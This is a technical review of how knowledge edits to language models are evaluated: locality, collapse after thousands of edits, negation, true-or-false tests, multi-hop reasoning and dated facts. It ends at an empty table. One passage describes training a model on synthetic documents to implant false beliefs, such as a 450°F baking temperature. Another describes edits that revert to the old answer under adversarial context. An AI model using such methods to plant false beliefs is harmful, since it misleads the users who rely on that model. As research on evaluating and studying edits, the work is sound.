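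The study also ranked ten editing methods on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.97 when the methods were ranked by the share of unchanged first choices and −0.09 when they were ranked by the usual scores. RLEdit, a method that trains an editor by reinforcement learning, kept the first choice on only 1.65% of the zsRE questions, yet its usual score was 36.7%, compared with 38.6% for the unedited model.

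This is strong evidence against the usual scores, but weaker evidence for the replacement. Unedited Llama 3 often starts its reply to a zsRE question with "The". If the edits teach it to start with the answer, its top choice for the first word changes even when its knowledge does not. The rate of whole-answer matches on unrelated zsRE questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at the common setting, which suggests that some of the change was in how replies begin. The study also validates its measure partly by showing that it agrees with the size of the disturbance inside the edited layers, but a comparison of outputs before and after the edit would be expected to track that. A developer who wants to know whether the model has kept its other facts still has to read or judge complete answers.

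### Near neighbours of the edited fact

Better scoring helps little if the questions are too remote from the edit to be affected by it. zsRE's locality questions are remote. For example, the record that Ni and colleagues print pairs an edit about Watts Humphrey's university with a question about an actor in *Hacksaw Ridge*. Questions about facts closely related to the edited one are a harder test.

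*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) edited facts in a model with an addressable memory by changing one row of that memory, then checked other facts stored in the same part. About 5% of the facts least similar to the edited one changed, compared with 21% of moderately similar facts and 50% of the most similar. Randomly chosen unrelated facts hardly changed, so testing only random questions would have made the edit look almost harmless.

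CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are closer to the edit because they share its relation and its old object. If an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the prompts ask about other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made these prompts harder by placing the edited statement about Darrieux before each one. This may also sway an unedited model, so the model's answers still need to be compared with those it gave before the edit.

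Other neighbours share the edited fact's subject. For an edit that changes the president of the United States, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* checks the country's capital, currency, language and continent. It leaves out the First Lady, because she should change with the president. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models answered only 41% to 65% of such same-subject questions correctly after single edits to well-known entities. These figures come from different subsets of edits, so they can't be used to rank the models.

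*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that any list of written questions covers too little of the neighbourhood around an edit. Its method adds random noise to the numerical representation of an edited prompt and compares the model's internal state before and after the edit. With GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's CounterFact locality score was 70.1%, not far below the unedited model's 78.7%, but the average similarity of the internal states was only 0.68, where 1 means no change. The method can explore far more of the neighbourhood than written questions can, but a noisy prompt doesn't correspond to anything a user could ask, so it is hard to say how many wrong answers a similarity of 0.68 implies.

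For the update at company X, a developer could ask where X has its headquarters, who runs its competitors, and a few questions unrelated to business. Each question needs at least one wording that the model has not trained on. The developer should ask the old model all the questions first, and report separately how many correct answers the updated model lost and how many answers changed.

### After thousands of edits

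Damage that is invisible after one edit can accumulate over many. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in rounds of 100 and tracked its performance on GLUE, a set of general language tasks. Performance fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. In a similar run on GPT-J, the overall size of one edited weight matrix grew about 200-fold.

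The study traces the collapse to a small number of dominant directions in the weight matrices that much of the model's general ability depends on. Its remedy, REVIVE, removes the parts of each edit that affect those directions. Models edited this way kept about 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits.

CounterFact's locality score is a poor measure of such a collapse. MEMIT's score fell from 89.7% to 48.1%, about the score expected from random noise.

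A high locality score can be just as misleading, because an edit that fails to take effect damages nothing. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* reports that GRACE had perfect locality on zsRE but scored 27.05% on paraphrases, compared with 27.00% for the unedited model. The unedited model averaged 52% across edited questions, paraphrases and locality, compared with 4% for ROME. A developer who relied on that average could choose a method that does almost nothing.

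Training on all the edits together avoids some of the collapse but not the loss of locality. Jeong and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 3,000 edits in mixed batches with LocFT-BF. The model scored over 99% on the edited wording for both datasets, but kept only 51.2% of its earlier token predictions on zsRE's locality questions and 1.9% on CounterFact's. The gap between the datasets fits the argument about near neighbours, although CounterFact's false and initially improbable answers may also require more disruptive edits. After the zsRE edits, the model's average on five general benchmarks stayed at 62.1%, so those benchmarks did not detect the changes.

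Jeong and colleagues also examined what the changed predictions became, using a similar training method with no protection for other knowledge. On CounterFact, 98% of the locality predictions changed. Only 19% of all locality predictions switched to a word from the new answer, while 79% changed to something else. Checking only whether the model now names Ruiz as the head of every company would therefore miss most of the damage.

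Their own method, KLOD, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85% and penalises changes to the probabilities of other words. It raised CounterFact locality from 1.9% to 44.8%, but the paraphrase score fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. Removing the 85% limit raised the paraphrase score to 62.4% but cut locality to 19.5%. With Qwen2.5, however, KLOD improved both scores. After 150,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, KLOD kept around 60% of the earlier predictions, about twice as many as LocFT-BF.

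## Errors that a paraphrase test misses: negation, true-or-false questions and inference

All paraphrases of a question have the same subject and the same right answer. If the updated fact is that Tomas Ruiz runs company X, then "Who runs X?" and "Who is in charge at X?" both mention X and have the answer "Tomas Ruiz". A model could pass the whole test by answering "Tomas Ruiz" to every question that mentions X.

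The update is meant to link the pair (X, chief executive) to Ruiz, but a link from X alone to Ruiz fits the training question just as well. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* makes the more general point that many different models fit a single edit perfectly but give different answers to every other question, so the editing method and the original model determine which model results. Paraphrases can't distinguish the two links because both lead to the same answer.

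Other questions can. The table assumes that Ida Holm founded X and that Ruiz studied in Lisbon.

| Test | Question or prompt | Right answer | Answer if X alone leads to Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who runs X? | Tomas Ruiz | Tomas Ruiz |
| Other relation | Who founded X? | Ida Holm | Tomas Ruiz |
| Negation | The chief executive of X is not … | Anyone else | Tomas Ruiz |
| True or false | The chief executive of X is Tomas Ruiz. | True | Unclear |
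| Multi-hop | Where did the chief executive of X study? | Lisbon | Tomas Ruiz |
| Related fact | Who ran X before the current chief executive? | Anna Berg | Tomas Ruiz |
| Reversal | Which company does Tomas Ruiz run? | X | Unclear |

### Negated prompts and negated edits

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits with each method, in batches of 100. The facts came from CounterFact, zsRE, Wiki-Counterfact (another set of false facts) and MQuAKE (built for multi-hop questions).

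One CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The ordinary version trains the model to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". Liu and colleagues also made a negated version, which trains it to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They gave both prompts to both edited models and counted how often the output was exactly "English". That answer is right if the edit and the prompt are both ordinary or both negated, and wrong otherwise.

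The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama 3, in per cent.

| | Ordinary edit, ordinary prompt (right) | Ordinary edit, negated prompt (wrong) | Negated edit, negated prompt (right) | Negated edit, ordinary prompt (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 96–98 | 76–86 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 94–96 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 77–96 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 59–74 | 34–56 |

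Including the word "not" in an edit made little difference to the model's answers on zsRE. A model edited to say that someone did *not* attend a university would usually name that university when asked where the person studied. These models would have scored well on an ordinary paraphrase test.

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Their exact-match results support this for three of the datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, models with ordinary edits rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt, and Qwen2.5's rates were also low, at 2% to 15%. The failure on that dataset appears only under the looser rule, which compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after "is not" in 76% to 81% of cases.

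A low rate doesn't prove that the model understood the negation either, because almost any continuation avoids the new answer, including "known" or "a". Liu and colleagues didn't score whether the continuation made a true statement. Adding that score to the test would be useful.

### Judging a statement true or false

In an ordinary editing test, the right answer is always the text that the edit trained the model to produce. To remove this advantage, Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its new answer, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model to answer "True" or "False". A model that has learned the new fact should answer "True".

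| | Llama 3, new answer produced | Llama 3, statement judged true | Qwen2.5, new answer produced | Qwen2.5, statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 46–77% | 65–94% | 27–37% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 60–71% | 63–97% | 46–55% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 16–34% | 14–72% | 12–74% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 46–66% | 6–62% | 13–19% |

Most methods did much worse on the statements. With MEMIT, for example, Qwen2.5 produced the new answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits but accepted only 37.3% of the matching statements. However, AlphaEdit's two scores for Llama 3 on Wiki-Counterfact were almost equal (65.4% and 65.8%), and with the EMMET method, Qwen2.5 produced only 38.2% of the new MQuAKE answers but accepted 74.1% of the statements.

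The EMMET result points to a gap in the test's design. The correct reply to every statement is "True", so a damaged model that calls everything true would score 100%. Each statement should be paired with one that should get "False", such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", and a fact should count as learned only if the model judges both correctly.

Liu and colleagues also dropped statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which sensibly removes facts it may already have accepted. But they kept those that changed from true to false and counted them as failures. For example, the unedited model might call 20 of 100 statements true. If it calls 4 of those 20 false after the edits, and 40 of the other 80 true, the reported accuracy is 40 out of 84, or 48%, compared with 50% for the 80 statements it first called false. A bias of this size can't explain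 the drops in the table.

A more serious concern is that the two tasks may not be equally hard. Liu and colleagues assume they roughly are, but completing a sentence can be easier for a model than judging whether it is true, even for facts learned in pretraining. Asking the unedited model to judge true and false statements about such facts would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

### The hidden state at the subject's name

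Liu and colleagues trace these failures to how locate-then-edit methods work. As with ROME, the edit changes the model's hidden state (the numbers a layer computes for a token) at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". Each method searches for a state there that leads to the new answer.

The edited models process text from left to right. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical up to the end of the name, so the hidden state there is the same in both. The edit therefore pushes the model towards "English" in the same way for both prompts before it has processed "not", and only later tokens and layers can counteract this.

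The same reasoning explains the negated edits. The search only has to find a hidden state that makes the model produce "English" after "is not". A state that encodes "does not speak English" might do this, but so would one that just makes the word "English" more likely, and the high error rates suggest that the search usually finds the second kind.

Liu and colleagues compare this with an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which small, meaningless changes to a picture of a panda make the classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and the objective doesn't require the change to make sense. They argue that this makes the problem intrinsic to precise editing.

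On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 77.5% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time when "not" was added to the prompt. A simple link from subject to answer doesn't explain this drop. Later processing in the model can override the edit's effect, at least for some facts and prompts.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* also traces part of the problem to a setting that most of these methods inherited from ROME and MEMIT. They search for the new hidden state with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces vectors whose lengths are far outside the model's normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 and allowing up to 100 steps instead of 25 brought the vectors back into that range. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone reduced overfitting more than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints designed to reduce it. MEMIT-LTI is one of the nine methods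 that Liu and colleagues tested, so some of the failures they found may be avoidable without abandoning this approach to editing.

### How unedited models handle "not"

Liu and colleagues give no results on the negated prompts for unedited models, which are also bad at negation. For *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Each pair has one candidate answer that suits the first prompt and one that suits the second. A model passes a prompt if it gives the suitable candidate a higher probability than the other.

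| | Ordinary prompts | Negated prompts | Probabilities shift the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |

The last column is the share of pairs in which adding the negation made the second candidate more likely relative to the first. This almost always happened, but the shift was often too small to change the model's preferred answer. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the later layers was partly responsible, because it promoted words associated with the prompt regardless of the negation. Restricting that attention raised Llama 3.1's score on negated prompts to 67.8%.

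An unedited model might therefore continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so about as often as an edited model says "English", the failures on the negation test would reflect a general weakness rather than a fault in the edit. The two studies use different prompts and scoring rules, so subtracting one study's failure rates from the other's would be meaningless. But because unedited models already fail nearly 50% of the time, the rates of 52% to 65% on MQuAKE are weak evidence against the editing methods. The rates of 83% to 89% on zsRE are harder to attribute to a general weakness.

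A developer can easily run the missing control by giving the unedited model negated prompts about well-known facts and counting how often it gives the answer that the negation excludes. It also helps to measure how much "not" lowers the probability of the new answer, since the model can respond to the negation without changing its final answer.

The negated edits are the stronger part of Liu and colleagues' evidence. A model trained on "is not English" and then asked an ordinary question has no negation to process in the test, so Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't explain its errors in the same way. These edits still caused errors on 76% to 86% of the CounterFact prompts.

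Adding negated facts to the edits hasn't solved the problem so far. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated statements into models that check text for false claims. The edits slightly improved the models' performance on negated text but worsened some of their judgements on ordinary text.

### Fine-tuning and other methods

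All nine methods in Liu and colleagues' study change the hidden state at the subject's name, so their results don't show what happens with other kinds of update. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* covers more kinds. It uses EVOKE, a set of 1,489 false edits, and makes one edit at a time. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. A related prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is", and the model fails if it assigns a higher probability to "Philadelphia" than to "musician". Another prompt tests the origin of Max Mosley, who is unrelated to the edit.

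The first column below is the share of paraphrases for which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The other two are error rates.

| | Paraphrases | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 8.5% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MEND | 77.6% | 26.0% | 60.1% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.4% | 72.9% | 18.3% |
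| Qwen3.5-9B, unedited | 13.0% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.2% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| MEND | 90.2% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| ROME | 98.6% | 67.3% | 18.4% |
| MEMIT | 99.2% | 75.3% | 18.6% |

As the account based on the subject's name predicts, ROME and MEMIT give the new answer to most other questions about the same subject, but give it to questions about other subjects only slightly more often than the unedited model does. Fine-tuning fails on both kinds of question, so it must make the new answer more likely almost everywhere. A method can show either pattern and still score near 99% on paraphrases.

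These results extend the criticism to fine-tuning on a single statement, but not to all fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about each false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The generated documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers that took the false fact for granted. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F.

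They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the fact but depended on it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually acted on the false temperature. Models edited with AlphaEdit generally failed these tasks, though the edits often instilled one aspect of a fact or one of its consequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because Slocum and colleagues had to break multi-paragraph descriptions into single-sentence edits for it. They also found that varied documents were a major reason the document-based method succeeded, which fits the earlier finding that models extract facts better from varied biographies.

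Even with this method, a model can use a fact and still label it false. One model, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law when solving physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to find what was wrong with a text that stated it. A model that uses a new fact can therefore fail a true-or-false test of it. Paraphrase tests can make the opposite error and pass a model that doesn't use the fact.

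Neither study gives results for negated prompts. It remains unclear how often models fail on negation after fine-tuning on varied documents, and how that rate compares with the same models' failure rate on facts learned in pretraining.

### Drawing conclusions from the new fact

A multi-hop question requires the model to combine the new fact with at least one other. For the Spike Hughes edit, EVOKE includes a question about the famous food associated with the city he comes from. The model has to connect Hughes to Philadelphia and Philadelphia to cheesesteaks. "Philadelphia" is a wrong answer, so a model that has only attached the city to his name will fail.

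MQuAKE, published in 2023, made such questions a standard test of editing. RippleEdits, from 2024, tests whether other facts change along with the edited one. For example, if X has a new chief executive, Anna Berg becomes the previous one. On both sets, the editing methods of the time could insert a fact but seldom its consequences. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that names Rishi Sunak as the new British prime minister but can't name the prime minister's wife.

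Reversed questions, such as "Which company does Tomas Ruiz run?", are especially hard for methods that edit the subject's representation. The edit changes what the model retrieves when it processes the name "X". The reversed question contains "Ruiz" instead, and the edit didn't target what the model retrieves for that name. This is why ROME needed separate edits for the two directions in the Space Needle example.

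Newer training methods do better on multi-hop questions, but paraphrase scores still predict accuracy on them poorly. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on the realistic updates in FictBio and on the false facts in MQuAKE-CF. The table gives accuracy when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Method | FictBio, reworded | FictBio, multi-hop | MQuAKE-CF, reworded | MQuAKE-CF, multi-hop |
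|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 72.0% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 23.7% |
| Distillation with direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 99.3% | 36.0% |
| Distillation with multi-hop questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% | 89.0% |

In the last two rows, the model learned to reproduce the answers of a copy that had the new fact in its prompt, but the training questions differed. On MQuAKE-CF, training on direct questions gave the higher paraphrase score, while training on multi-hop questions gave a multi-hop score more than twice as high. A developer who chose between the two by paraphrase accuracy would have picked the model that was much worse at multi-hop questions.

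The fine-tuned model also scored 100% on the reworded questions in both datasets, but its multi-hop scores differed enormously between them. One likely reason is that MQuAKE-CF's edits are false and often implausible, so they conflict with other things the model has learned. Its questions can also depend on up to four edited facts. FictBio is closer to a developer's usual problem, though its 38 updates make it a small test.

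### Reasoning before answering

Most users let a chat model write more than a bare answer, which can help it combine facts. After one step of reasoning, the model has written the name of the city and only has to answer a simple question about Philadelphia.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* tested this in an ordinary chat format, without telling the model to reason step by step. A judge scored from 0 to 100 how well the replies used the new fact. These are the average scores on EVOKE's multi-hop questions:

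| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Models edited with ROME or MEMIT often gave correct two-step answers, even though the same edited models failed most questions about other relations. For Qwen3.5 with ROME, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got none, so the average score mostly reflects complete successes and failures. This edited model worked through the two steps in order in 81.3% of its correct replies, compared with 75% for the unedited model. On a sample of 100 replies, the judge's scores agreed closely with human ratings.

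The paper attributes the higher scores of newer models to better general reasoning. Newer models score higher with ROME and MEMIT but not with fine-tuning, and four models from different families are too few to establish a pattern.

In some of the printed replies, the model invents details to fit an edit. After an edit that moved a German railway station to Switzerland, Qwen3.5 correctly listed Switzerland's official languages but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau. Another edit changed a language from English to German, and the test question was about its language family. Both languages are Germanic, so the model could answer correctly without using the edit. A multi-hop question can test an edit only if the old and new facts lead to different answers.

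Gao and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its accuracy on direct questions about FictBio fell from 90.3% to 5.3% with ROME and from 96.5% to 17.5% with AlphaEdit. Multi-hop accuracy stayed below 4% for both. Fine-tuning did much better, with accuracy of 96.5% on direct questions and 83.5% on multi-hop ones.

The two studies differ in the model, the number of edits it holds at once, the facts and the scoring, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The old answer also has more chances to reappear in longer reasoning. Some models state the new fact and then deny it, a pattern that *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls epistemic dissonance. A developer testing an update should use the reasoning setting that users will have, because a score without reasoning doesn't predict the score with it, in either direction.

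Reasoning is easier still when the prompt contains the new facts. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* trains models to reason over edited facts that a search program retrieves for each question, so its results are open-book.

### Failures to combine facts the model has learned

A model can fail a multi-hop question even though it has learned both facts needed to answer it. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, demonstrated this in models that had not been edited. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about a single fact, such as "When was Thierry born?", but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

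Adding texts that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%. For people who never appeared in such texts, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Someone who judged these models only by two-step questions would wrongly conclude that they had not learned the biographies.

Whether a model can use a fact in inference also depends on the fact's position in the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on symbolic facts, only some of which appeared in two-step training questions. The model could eventually use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step, but it failed when the second fact had never been the second step of a training question. Zhang and colleagues found that in both cases the lower layers produced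 a usable representation of the entity linking the two facts. But in training on single facts, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up another fact.

For company X, this suggests that "Where did the chief executive of X study?" should be easier than "Who runs the company that Ida Holm founded?" The first question starts with the new fact and continues with an older one about Ruiz. The second requires the model to use the new fact in the second step, which it had no chance to learn during training. A developer should report results for the two kinds of question separately.

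*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one invented fact with a natural one. Most multi-hop tests of editing pair a new fact with an old one, so an inability to combine facts is a weaker explanation for failure on those tests than on a test with several new facts.

Special architectures may eventually reduce the problem. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed models that process their input twice and pass the linking entity to the second round as if it were a word. When trained only on the answers, two of the three versions answered questions with unpractised linking entities almost perfectly. When trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, the models improved at first and then got worse, even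 though they could still recall both facts.

Large current models are better at this but far from reliable. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions about facts it already knew, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A score of 60% on two-step questions about updated facts could therefore mean that the update worked as well as ordinary learning.

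The control that separates a failed update from a general inability is to ask the same kind of multi-hop question about facts the update didn't touch. The developer first asks about each component fact on its own and keeps only the multi-hop questions for which the model gets every component right. Let $c_{\text{new}}$ be its accuracy on the remaining questions that involve an updated fact, and $c_{\text{old}}$ its accuracy on matched questions that involve only old facts. The ratio

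$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}}$$

then compares the model's use of updated facts with its use of old ones. If $c_{\text{old}}$ is 60% and $c_{\text{new}}$ is 54%, the ratio is 0.9, and most of the failures reflect a general difficulty in combining facts. If $c_{\text{new}}$ is 12%, the ratio is 0.2, and the model has not integrated the updates as well as its older knowledge. The same comparison works for negated, reversed and true-or-false questions.

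The matching needs care because pretraining text may directly state the answer to an old multi-hop question. For example, a profile of Anna Berg could mention in one sentence that the head of X studied in Oslo, so the model wouldn't need to combine two facts. That would raise $c_{\text{old}}$ and make the update look worse than it is. Obscure facts that rarely appear together make a fairer comparison. Testing the model with the new fact in the prompt can't replace this comparison, because models that can't combine two stored facts can often combine facts they have just read.

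Gao and colleagues applied a version of this control to MQuAKE-CF by removing cases with questions that the unedited model couldn't answer from its original knowledge. On the remaining cases, the fine-tuned model answered every reworded direct question correctly but only 23.7% of the multi-hop questions. The unedited model may have answered some questions from memorised combinations, and some questions involve several edits. Even so, a general inability to answer multi-hop questions can't account for a drop that large. The same model reached 89.0% after training on multi-hop questions, which confirms that it could use the new facts to answer them.

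## What becomes of the old answer

When Tomas Ruiz takes over from Anna Berg as chief executive of company X, it remains true that Berg ran X in 2024. An updated model should name Ruiz when asked who runs X now and Berg when asked who ran it in 2024. This requirement applies to facts that change over time, but not to corrected errors.

Suppose Ruiz took over in March 2026. The table compares a model that has learned the change with one that now gives the new name for every date.

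| Question | Model that learned the change | Model with the old answer overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs X? | Tomas Ruiz | Tomas Ruiz |
| Who is in charge at X? | Tomas Ruiz | Tomas Ruiz |
| Who ran X in 2024? | Anna Berg | Tomas Ruiz |

The first two questions are paraphrases of each other, and both models answer them correctly. Only the question about 2024 distinguishes the models. Adding more paraphrases wouldn't help tell them apart, because the paraphrases would all have the same right answer.

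### Asking for the previous answer

SituatedQA's timelines list both the current and the previous answer to a question, so Zhang and Choi could ask for either. They tested the closed-book BART model on 529 current and 373 previous answers. To ask for a previous answer, they put the word "previously" in front of the question. These are the exact-match scores:

| | Current answer | Previous answer |
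|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| With "previously" | 18.5% | 4.8% |
| After fine-tuning for the task | 18.9% | 8.0% |

In the first row, the model received the same plain question for both columns, so the 4.0% is the share of replies that happened to match the previous answer. Adding "previously" to the question produced only about three more matches out of 373. Fine-tuning helped more, but Zhang and Choi trained separate models for current and previous answers, so the last row doesn't show that one model could give both. Nobody had edited these models, which date from before 2022, so the low scores reflect weak knowledge of the past rather than damage from an update.

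Zhang and Choi also put dates in the questions, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" After fine-tuning, the closed-book model answered 18.3% of dated questions correctly. 25.9% of its replies were correct for at least one date in the data, so about 8% were correct only for a date other than the one in the question.

Adding a date to a question can also lower a model's accuracy when the answer doesn't depend on time. Before fine-tuning, BART's accuracy on 400 such questions fell from 27.2% to 19.5% when they included a date. A developer who finds low scores on dated questions should therefore check whether dates cause a similar drop for facts that never change.

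### Editing facts that have dates

*History Matters* (2023) introduced AToKe, a benchmark that tests models on both current and historical facts after each edit. Existing editing methods damaged the historical knowledge. As a remedy, the paper proposed METO, which edits the old and new facts together and trains the model to predict the time of each.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, built a larger test, TimeConflict, with 22,708 changes in 24 relations from Wikidata. In one record, John Tory is mayor of Toronto until February 2023 and Olivia Chow is mayor from July 2023. They also adapted CounterFact so that the true answer applies before 2027 and the false one applies from 2027 onwards.

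Each fact has questions with a recent date, an earlier date and no date, and the edited model has to write the answer itself. Huang and colleagues count a fact as "both right" if the model gives the new answer for the recent date and the old answer for the earlier one. The table gives percentages for 1,000 facts per dataset.

| | Recent date | Recent date, reworded | No date | Earlier date | Both right |
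|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL, CounterFact** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.4 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| PRISM Edit | 87.5 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 96.1 | 84.1 |
| **Llama 3 8B, real changes** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 19.4 |
| GRACE | 95.1 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 48.1 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 |

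AlphaEdit clearly overwrote the old answers in GPT-2 XL. The edited model scored 87.3% on reworded questions about the present, but only 1.5% on questions about the past, far below the unedited model. Huang and colleagues had given AlphaEdit the old fact as a separate edit alongside the new one.

GRACE's results show why dated questions also need held-out wordings. It got both answers right for 93.5% of the real changes when the questions used the same wording as the edits. On reworded questions with a recent date, it scored 7.5%, the same as the unedited model.

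The unedited Llama 3 answered only 15.7% of the historical questions about real changes. So for most of these facts, the test measures whether an editor can add two answers, not whether it preserves an old one.

Huang and colleagues explain the overwriting by tracing how Llama 3 processes dated prompts. In the early layers, the model's internal state at the subject's name is nearly the same whatever the date, and the date affects the answer only in later layers. Locate-then-edit methods change the early layers. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the inputs to an edited layer at the subject's name, with a recent and an earlier date, and let $\Delta W$ be the change to the layer's weights. Then

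$$\lVert \Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}} \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, \lVert k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}} \rVert,$$

so if the two inputs are almost identical, the edit has almost the same effect for both dates. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no better optimiser can overcome.

That conclusion is too strong for prompts that begin with the date. The reported cosine similarity between the internal states is at least 0.97, but at 0.97, two vectors of equal length still differ by about a quarter of that length. With GPT-J, AlphaEdit got both answers right for 95.3% of the real changes, so separate edits for the two dates can work. However, the limit is exact when the date comes after the name, as in "Who ran X in 2024?", because the model hasn't yet processed the date when it reaches "X", just as it hasn't yet processed "not" in the negated prompts.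 A test should therefore include questions with the date in both positions.

PRISM Edit searches for a single internal state that leads to the right answer whether a question gives a recent date, an earlier date or no date. The model's later layers then select the answer. Huang and colleagues inserted such states directly into Llama 3 for 100 facts, and the model answered correctly in all three cases for 98% of the facts. States trained only on the new answer worked with recent dates and with no date, but almost always failed with earlier dates. An ordinary paraphrase test, whose questions give no dates, would have missed this failure.

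### Old answers that return when they should not

An update can also fail in the opposite way, when the model gives the old answer to a question about the present. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In the paper's example, an edited Llama 3 correctly completed "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump, but answered Joe Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the prompt.

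The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the old answer to CounterFact prompts when one of three kinds of text came before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that states the old fact.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
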